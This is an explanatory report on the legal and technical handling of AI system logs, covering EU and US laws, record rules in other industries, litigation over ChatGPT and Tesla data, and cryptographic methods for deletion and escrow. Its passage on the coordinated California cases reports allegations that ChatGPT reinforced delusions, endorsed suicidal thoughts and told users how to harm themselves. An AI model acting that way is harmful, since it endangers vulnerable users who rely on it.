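A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the EU legal requirements that the standard covers. For Article 12, such a standard could determine in practice what a log contains.

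*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two draft standards with different roles. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, sets out common capabilities and requirements for AI system logging. National bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, 2025). It reached its final draft that spring, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it at that stage in September. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, would connect the technical work to the AI Act. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*), six months before the first duties apply, but the EU must formally recognise the standard before anyone can rely on the presumption.

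The draft international standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) covers the security of logs and their use in audits. Its final wording will matter a great deal, because "security" could mean keeping intruders out or letting an outsider tell when the company itself has changed an entry. Even a strict standard would be voluntary, because a provider may show compliance in another way.

Late standards were a main reason for postponing the duties, and official guidance has also been late. The law required the European Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025, but it published only a draft, eight weeks late (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

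### California and New York

Two American states regulate the developers of the most powerful models: California, through SB 53, and New York, through the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The rewritten act closely follows California's law, with some differences, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

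| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Documents | A published safety framework, a public report on each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Largely the same |
| Retention | Anything the developer redacted from a published document, for five years | The same |
| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident has happened |
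| Who receives them | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The New York deadline comes from Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Summaries of the New York fines differ. BillTrack50 lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* mentions a cap of $1 million per violation, which is also California's limit.

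The five-year retention duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers only what a developer redacts from its report. If the developer publishes a one-page summary of a test with no redactions, this rule doesn't require it to keep the transcripts behind the summary. Neither law contains a general duty to log what a model does in use.

The incidents SB 53 covers are also rare. They include stolen model weights that lead to an injury, and a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would normally not be covered. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited", which seems fair.

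New York's legislature passed a better rule on test records in June 2025, but the amendment repealed it. The rule would have required developers to keep the details of their tests for as long as the model was in use plus five years, fully enough for someone else to repeat the tests. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the bill also required outside audits. That requirement is gone too, although six large companies have since promised the White House that they will hire auditors. New York could still tighten the requirements, because the amended act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

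Private claimants can't sue under the RAISE Act, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* points out. A family would need another legal ground for a claim and another way to get the records.

### How other industries protect their records

Much earlier, regulators of stockbrokers, drug makers and aircraft also faced the problem that the companies they inspect keep the records. The table compares these regulators' rules with the AI laws.

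| Rule | What to record | Protection against alteration | Retention | Who may inspect | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; technical documentation | No specific measure for logs | Logs six months or more; documentation 10 years | National authorities and, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, model reports, incidents | No specific measure | Five years for redacted material | State agencies receive reports; the public reads the published parts | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, or by one account $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
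| SEC Rule 17a-4 (US brokers) | Trades, accounts, business messages | Unalterable storage, or an audit trail that can recreate the original | Mostly three or six years | The SEC, state and industry regulators | Fines, sometimes over $100 million |
| 21 CFR Part 11 (US drugs and medical devices) | Electronic records that other FDA rules require | Time-stamped audit trail that preserves old values | Set by the other rule | FDA inspectors | Warnings, rejected data, seizure, prosecution |
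| Crash recorders in US cars | Speed, braking, accelerator and other data around a crash | The recorder locks the data once an airbag opens | No fixed period | The owner, or others with consent, a court order or another legal ground | Fines and recalls |
| US airline flight recorders | Flight measurements and cockpit sound | Crash-resistant unit; the operator must preserve it after an accident | 25 hours of data, and 2 or 25 of sound; at least 60 days after an accident | The NTSB and the aviation regulator | Fines, loss of licence |

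AI laws require companies to keep certain records but give very little guidance on how to show who has held them and that nobody has changed them.

#### Brokers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, lets brokers keep their records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or in an ordinary system that can recreate the original record and logs every change and deletion. The log must include the time and, where applicable, the person responsible. If this rule covered the email agent's log, the version without Alvarez's name would still exist after the administrator's June edit.

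The SEC also requires either an outside company or one of the broker's senior executives to promise it in writing that they will hand over the records if the broker doesn't. Using an executive is more convenient but is a weaker safeguard, since the executive works for the broker.

Unalterable storage preserves only the messages that reach it. In 2021 J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm paid the SEC $125 million because staff had discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones, and the firm had not kept the messages. An AI developer whose engineers approve a release in a private chat has the same gap in its records. A fine that large gives firms a reason to look for such gaps that a storage rule alone does not provide.

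#### Drug makers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires audit trails in which changes do not obscure earlier entries. Its Part 11 also deals with two problems that tamper-evident logs do not solve. The company must validate its computer systems for accuracy and reliability, which addresses faults like Horizon's. A signed electronic record must also show the signer's name, the time and what the signature meant, such as "reviewed" or "approved", so a bare entry like "confirmed_by=user:alvarez" would not qualify as a signature.

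#### Cars and aircraft

US law doesn't require crash recorders in cars, but nearly all new cars have them, and federal rules set what they must store. Under the long-standing version of these rules, recorders must store speed, brake use and accelerator position for the last five seconds before a crash. The manufacturer must also make sure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available, so an investigator can read the pedal data without asking the manufacturer to interpret it. AI logs have no equivalent requirement, and a log in a private format is of limited use to an outsider even if every hash matches.

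Aviation has the clearest custody rule. After an accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all related records until the NTSB takes custody of them. The operator may move wreckage only for reasons such as rescuing people or protecting the public, and must first photograph or sketch where things lay, if possible. Article 73 also permits urgent changes to an AI system, but it doesn't require first saving a copy of the model, its settings and its logs, which would be the equivalent of the photograph.

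### Whether the law should prescribe integrity measures

The main argument for a legal requirement is that by the time a claimant, a court or a regulator wants proof of a record's integrity, it is too late to create it. Ordinary litigation also gives companies little reason to prepare that proof in advance, since US federal courts admit plain logs without hashes. A company that expects its records to be used against it has even less reason.

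#### Cost

The computing costs little, even for the most complete of the recent logging systems. Validating the software, training staff and documenting all of it cost far more. The FDA's experience with Part 11, which it issued in 1997, is a warning. By 2003 companies were complaining that the rule raised costs and discouraged new technology with little benefit to public health, and the agency announced that it would stop enforcing parts of the rule in most cases, including the audit-trail requirement.

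That is a good argument against a long rulebook, but a weaker one against requiring only that outsiders be able to detect changes to a log. Small deployers mostly rent their AI systems, so the provider could build change detection once for all its customers.

#### Security and privacy

A permanent store of everybody's conversations would attract thieves, and giving an outside company access to it would create another way in. The SEC used to require brokers to give an outside company access to their electronic records, and brokers objected partly on security grounds. In 2022, the SEC gave them the option of using an executive instead.

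Unalterable storage can also conflict with a person's right to have their data deleted. Both problems mostly disappear if the company encrypts each record separately and the outsider holds only hashes, as in Agent Flight Recorder. But a deleted record can no longer be used to settle a dispute.

#### Premature standards

The EU has already postponed its logging duties because the standards weren't ready. Adding more requirements could cause another delay, and a technology chosen too early could become outdated. The SEC's original rule, for example, required unalterable storage from 1997 and offered no alternative until 2022, so many brokers kept a separate archive only to satisfy the rule.

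What AI systems should log is still unsettled. Engineers disagree about how much of an agent's context to save, for instance, and the right answer may change with the next generation of agents. Methods for showing that a file hasn't changed are much older. The standard for trusted timestamps dates from 2001 and works whatever the log contains.

EU law also has a technology-neutral rule that the AI Act could adopt. Since 2018, investment firms have had to keep records so that any correction, and the contents before the correction, are easy to find, and so that nobody can alter the records in any other way. The AI Act would also need to require a copy of the log's hash to be kept outside the company, because a firm that controls its whole system could break the rule without leaving a trace.

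#### An incentive to log less

Stricter protection of records might lead companies to record less. If every entry is permanent and a claimant may read it, a cautious lawyer will advise logging as little as the law allows. Under Article 12 that could be very little, since the provider decides which events are relevant. An integrity rule therefore needs a list of minimum contents, like the one the Act already has for biometric identification. For a hiring tool, the list could start with the model version, the input, the score and any human decision to overrule it.

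On balance, the law should require that outsiders can detect changes to the records, and leave the method to standards. The requirement could begin with high-risk systems and the tests that frontier developers report to the state. Covering every chatbot at once would strengthen the cost objection.

### Whether six months is long enough

The six-month period in the AI Act is a minimum. Companies must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which may be longer, though data protection law may require a shorter one. But each company initially decides what is appropriate, and many will choose six months.

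Keeping logs for six months is probably enough for a fault that people notice immediately, such as a power cut, but six months is too short for harms that show up only as a pattern. Suppose a hiring tool invites 20% of men to an interview and 17% of equally qualified women. No single applicant can see the difference. An investigator would need about 2,600 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. If the employer receives 200 applications a month, half from women, collecting that many takes 26 months, so an employer that deletes its logs every six months would never have enough.

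Since October 2025, California's employment rules have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Brokers must keep business messages for three years. The EU's new product liability law generally allows claims for up to ten years after a product goes on sale, which is longer than either retention period.

The Act also allows logs to be deleted sooner than technical documentation. In the fourth year after a system goes on sale, an authority can still demand the documentation and read how the provider designed the system, but the logs showing how it treated a particular applicant in the first year may have been deleted. Horizon's victims needed records from many years back. Seema Misra, for example, cleared her name 11 years after her trial.

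Privacy is a better reason than storage for the short period, because the logs hold job applications, medical questions and private messages. The 12 gigabytes a day estimated earlier for 100,000 agent actions would come to about 26 terabytes over six years, which fits on a couple of large hard disks. A regulator could protect privacy by setting different periods for different parts of the log. For example, the time, model version, score and hashes might stay for six years, while the full text moves to locked storage after six months and is deleted after three years unless somebody has complained. The investigator of the hiring tool could then still count how many men and women got interviews, if the six-year record included the applicants' sex or a protected way to look it up.

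The retention period could also depend on how long people take to notice that something is wrong. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet over Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time. It kept only the last two hours, so it recorded over the whole event. Congress ordered a change to 25 hours a few months later. Investigators could have the same problem with a hiring tool that keeps six months of logs, because a pattern may take years to notice.

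## Deletion, litigation holds and disclosure

A company may normally delete a record once its retention period ends. But under the rules of US civil courts, it must preserve the record once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit in which the record would matter. It usually does this through a litigation hold, which suspends routine deletion. A party that loses or destroys evidence it had a duty to keep commits spoliation.

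### When the duty to preserve begins

The duty to preserve records begins with a lawsuit at the latest, but a letter threatening one or an accident serious enough to make a claim likely can trigger it earlier. Suppose the firm whose agent emailed a client's file deletes log entries after 90 days, so it will delete the entries for 6 March on 4 June. If the client's lawyer threatens to sue on 1 June, the firm has three days to stop the deletion. If the letter arrives on 10 June, the entries are already gone, and the firm probably hasn't breached the duty unless it had an earlier reason to expect the dispute. A manager's message from March predicting a lawsuit could be such a reason.

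Asking staff to keep their documents doesn't stop automatic deletion. An engineer has to exempt the relevant log entries and save the model version, the agent's instructions and its memory files. The firm may also have to ask the model's provider to keep its own records. The firm should write down when the hold began, who switched off which deletion program, and the hashes of the data that still existed. Otherwise it will have trouble showing that a missing entry was deleted before the duty to preserve records began.

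### Carelessness and intent under Rule 37(e)

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) limits what a judge may do about lost electronic data. The rule creates no duty to preserve and relies on the one that courts had already developed, as Grimm (2015), the judge from the yacht case, explains. He lists three findings that must come first:

1. The party should have preserved the data because it expected litigation.
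2. It failed to take reasonable steps to do so.
3. Nobody can restore the data or replace it through further discovery, the process in which the parties obtain evidence from each other.

The judge's next options depend on harm and intent. *Lopez v. Cardenas Markets, LLC* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, lists the main ones.

| Further finding | What the judge may do |
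|---|---|
| The loss harmed the other side's case | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss |
| The party intended to deprive the other side of the data | Presume that the data was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or end the case in the other side's favour |

The intent requirement dates from December 2015. Allman (2020) describes it as stricter than the "culpable state of mind" that some courts had accepted before, which could include negligence. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that data lost by accident might have helped either side, so accidental loss is a poor reason to assume the data would have hurt the party that lost it. In a Nevada case against the car-parts retailer AutoZone, a U.S. District Court found that AutoZone's loss of evidence had harmed the plaintiff's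 case but was not intentional, so the court could order only the milder measures.

Automatic deletion alone is no longer much of an excuse for losing data. The previous rule, from 2006, generally protected parties that lost data through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system. The committee called that rule inadequate in the commentary that e-Discovery Team reproduces. Judges now ask whether the party took reasonable steps to stop the deletion.

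In the email case, the firm would be careless if its lawyer forgot to tell the engineers about the letter of 1 June. It would look much worse if an administrator cut the retention period from 90 days to 80 on 2 June, which would delete the March entries at once. The same entries would be missing either way, so the client needs a record of who changed the deletion settings and when to tell these cases apart. Changes to those settings therefore belong in the tamper-evident log too.

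Without such a record, intent is hard to prove, because the party that lost the data also holds the evidence of its intent. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, judges can't use their general powers or state law to avoid the rule. Allman (2024) reports that most judges decide the question of intent themselves, but some leave it to the jury. The rule is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake, but it also helps one that deletes data quickly and keeps no record of why.

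### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI want ChatGPT's output logs, which could show how often it reproduces their articles. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether it could instead set aside the chats that users wanted to delete, or anonymise them. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

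By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would take such steps without a court order. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered it in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, including those a user or a privacy law required it to delete. Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider the order.

OpenAI objected in a filing of 3 June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the preservation order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified such a broad order. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, left the order in place on 26 June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User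 Data* (2025). Some probably do, but people also delete chats about their health or their marriages, and the order covered those too.

Wang had promised that the order was "not forever" (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025), and it ended in October 2025 (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, 2025). OpenAI could resume normal deletion effective 26 September, but had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue preserving those from accounts that the publishers flagged.

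#### The 20 million chats

Preserving a chat doesn't give the other side access to it. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats after removing details that could identify users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and that the order did not affect OpenAI's business customers.

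OpenAI disputed that the chats were relevant and again objected on privacy grounds. Wang ruled in December that the company had not shown how users would be at risk, given the de-identification and a protective order, which restricts who may see evidence and what they may do with it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld her orders, finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

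The sample left out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. It also ended six months before the preservation order began, so none of the chats saved under that order could be in it. If Stein's inference is right, the sample understates the amount of copying. Suppose users delete one chat in ten, and copied articles appear in 3% of the deleted chats and 1% of the others. The true rate would be 1.2%, but the sample would show about 1%.

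In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes Wang's finding that Vinnie Monaco, the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf, "was not sufficiently or properly prepared".

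None of these rulings found that OpenAI had falsified a log. But OpenAI knows how its systems work, chose the witness who explained them, and had the chats de-identified before the publishers saw them. De-identification changes the text, so a released chat no longer matches any hash made when the conversation took place. To check the released chats, a neutral examiner would need the originals, their old hashes and the de-identification program. The examiner could then compare a few hundred released chats with their originals.

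An outsider can also check that a sample is random if the company publishes a hash of its numbered list of chats before the two sides agree on the random seed used to pick from it. This stops the company from steering the selection towards harmless chats, though it could still have left some chats off the list.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour. Its driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and looking for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Their lawyers wanted the "snapshot", a package of camera images and other data that the car compiles after a crash.

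Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* traces what happened to a snapshot of the crash data, using court records and testimony. The car sent the snapshot to Tesla straight after the crash, Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Tesla had designed it to do. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

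The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using two identification numbers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. The plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' specialist, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected because starting it could trigger software updates and endanger the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead and within minutes found the snapshot and the server's confirmation.

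That confirmation showed that Tesla had once held the record it said it had never received. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. In a deposition reported in *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* (Bolado, 2025), a Tesla engineer could not explain how the data had been deleted or moved. But Judge Beth Bloom wrote that Tesla had the data on its servers all along. Tesla could have deleted the central copy and still had the data, because its system unpacks each snapshot and spreads the files over several servers, where they could remain after the original package was deleted.

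#### The sanctions ruling and the verdict

The plaintiffs asked Bloom either to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial or to treat the car as defective. She refused both requests on 14 April 2025 in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She applied Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying discovery orders, rather than Rule 37(e). A default judgment under Rule 37(b) also normally requires wilful misconduct or bad faith, and Bloom found only negligence. The plaintiffs had the data three months before the trial, so the harm from the delay was mainly lost time and money. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs for recovering and analysing the data, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

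In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share of the compensation about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The missing data may have hurt the company far more at trial than in the sanctions ruling. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that Bloom had ruled the handling of the data irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla also quoted the plaintiffs' own expert, who told the press that the jury had understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up, though she could only guess at the jurors' reasons.

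Carrier Management (2026) reported that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or reduce the punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* covers their brief but wrongly says that the judge in this case sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025. According to CleanTechnica (2025), that ruling came from a separate Florida state case, in which Tesla had disregarded two 2023 orders to hand over documents.

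Even if Tesla made an honest mistake, its statement that the data didn't exist was only as reliable as its search. The plaintiffs could disprove it because the police, who had no stake in the lawsuit, had kept the car's computers for five years. Both sides found the snapshot useful. Tesla's lawyer called it "amazingly helpful" because it showed that McGee had had time to react. The plaintiffs used it to show that the car had detected another vehicle about 170 feet away, a little under two seconds before impact at that speed, and had not warned him that the road was ending.

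Later claimants may not be able to recover data this way. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases in California

Families suing a chatbot company rarely have anything like the car's computer. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI as JCCP 5431. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that the cases come from several counties, including Los Angeles and San Diego, and that a San Francisco judge will now manage them together.

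The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) addresses the petition to coordinate the cases but not access to chat logs, and no ruling on the logs appears to have become public since. Such a ruling could settle, for all twelve cases, what OpenAI has to preserve and in what form it hands over chats.

Unlike the publishers, these families need the complete history of a single account, with the model version and any safety warnings. A random sample of 20 million chats can show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, but it will almost certainly miss most of one person's conversations. Privacy is a weaker objection here, because the family usually represents the user. OpenAI's stated practice in 2025 was to remove a deleted chat within 30 days, so a family's lawyer should name the account in a preservation letter straight away.

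### The EU Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, a company's failure to disclose evidence counts against it even if nobody can prove bad intent. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. The client whose confidential file went to a press address could not use the new directive, because it protects only individuals and excludes purely financial loss.

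Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The judge has to consider trade secrets and can restrict who sees them. The judge can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a log with a million lines. A defendant can also ask for the claimant's evidence, such as the chats on the claimant's phone.

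Under Article 10 the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that Article 9 requires it to disclose.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

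If the claimant still has excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link after disclosure, for example because the technology is so complex, the court must presume one or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a man follows a chatbot's advice on mixing medicines and ends up in hospital. His doctor's report and screenshots probably make his claim plausible. The court orders the company to disclose the log of the conversation and its tests of that model version. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The man still has to show that the advice caused his illness, though the court presumes that too if his illness is typical of the defect.

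The outcome is less clear if the company deleted the log before he complained. A deleted log is no longer at the company's disposal, so the first presumption may not apply, in which case the man would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. A company that deletes early could therefore do better than one that keeps its logs and refuses to hand them over. The directive's preamble partly addresses this problem by counting a product's lack of legally required logging as a breach of a safety requirement. But the AI Act's logging duty starts only in December 2027 and covers few chatbots.

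#### National laws

The directive works through national laws, which member states must bring into force by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, and the courts there can only interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. The details may also vary between states that meet the deadline, because Article 9 leaves national rules on pre-trial disclosure in place. A claimant should therefore check the national act, and when the product went on the market, before relying on the presumption.

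### Reconciling deletion with evidence

Keeping logs as evidence can conflict with users' privacy and developers' trade secrets, and some chats are protected from disclosure even in court. In June 2026 a New York judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). EU data protection law lets a company refuse a deletion request if it needs the data for a legal claim. That exception covers only necessary data, so applying it to every user's chats because a few might matter would be hard to justify.

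A narrower hold is often enough. Suppose users delete 10 million chats a day, and a court wants to know how many contain copied articles. The company could de-identify and keep a random one in a thousand, or 10,000 chats a day. If the true rate were 1%, one day's sample would estimate it to within about 0.2 percentage points. This would have answered much of the publishers' question while letting 99.9% of the deletions go ahead. For a dispute about one person, the hold should cover that person's account.

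#### Deleting the text and keeping a hash

A company can also delete a message but leave its hash in the log, so that the hash chain or Merkle tree still checks. For short messages this can fail to delete anything. Suppose a user gives an assistant a four-digit PIN and later deletes the message. The log still contains this:

```
SHA-256("1234") = 03ac6742...
```

Anyone who sees the hash of a four-digit PIN can find the PIN in a fraction of a second by trying all 10,000 possibilities. The same attack works on the hash of a common question about an illness, because an ordinary graphics chip can test billions of guesses per second.

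The random number that software can add to prevent this is called a salt:

```
stored value = H(salt || message)
```

An attacker who tried a trillion salts per second would need around ten billion billion years to try every possible 128-bit salt. But the salt has to stay secret, because if the company stores it next to the hash, the attacker can add it to each of the 10,000 guesses.

If the company destroys the salt together with the message, nobody can recover the PIN or check a copy of the message against the log. The remaining hash shows only that an entry existed at that point. It would be better for the user's app to keep the message and the salt while the company deletes both. The user can then prove months later what the message was, and the company can't recover it. An investigator who has neither the user's copy nor the salt learns nothing about the content.

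#### Destroying the encryption key

If the company encrypts each record with its own key and builds the log from the encrypted versions, it can delete a record by destroying the key. The hashes still match. Destroying the key also makes copies on old backup tapes unreadable, which is easier than finding every tape. The times and lengths of the messages may still be visible, and an outsider can't confirm that no copy of the key survives.

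Destroying a key during a litigation hold is as serious as destroying the record. The program that deletes keys therefore has to check for holds first, and the company should log when and why each key was destroyed and which person or program was responsible. If a user asks for deletion while a hold covers the account, the company can remove the chat from its ordinary systems and keep the key in restricted storage until the hold ends.

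#### Giving part of the key to an outsider

In escrow, a third party keeps something and releases it only under agreed conditions. The third party doesn't have to hold the chats themselves, only part of a key. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a way to split a key in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets another point on the line:

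```
key = 1234, slope = 56
company:         (1, 1290)
escrow agent:    (2, 1346)
court's expert:  (3, 1402)
```

Any two holders can draw the line and find the key. From the first two points, the slope is 1346 - 1290 = 56, so the key is 1290 - 56 = 1234. One point isn't enough, because a line of any slope could pass through it. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

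The company can't read a locked record by itself, and it can't block access by destroying its share, because the other two holders can still unlock the record with theirs. But it could delete the encrypted record, so a copy must be kept outside the company. To honour a user's deletion request, at least two holders must destroy their shares. The escrow agent also needs to be independent. An agent that gets most of its income from one AI company has the same conflict of interest as an auditor that does.

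#### Inspection under a protective order

When a company's secret is a model's weights or training data, a court can let the other side's experts inspect it but not copy it. The protective order can limit access to named experts, require a computer with no internet connection, and let the company check the experts' notes for secrets before the experts take them away.

The drawback is that the experts often work on the custodian's own machines. OpenAI gave the publishers' experts virtual machines, which are computers simulated on a larger server, to search its training data. In November 2024, the publishers' lawyers wrote to the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the experts' search results on one of these machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the experts had to redo a lot of work. The lawyers said they had no reason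 to think the erasure was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a settings change the publishers had requested.

The experts could protect themselves by sending a hash of their results to an outsider each evening and keeping an encrypted copy with a neutral party. The order should also require a log of every search, including those that found nothing, because the company may later cite a failed search as evidence that the material was never there.
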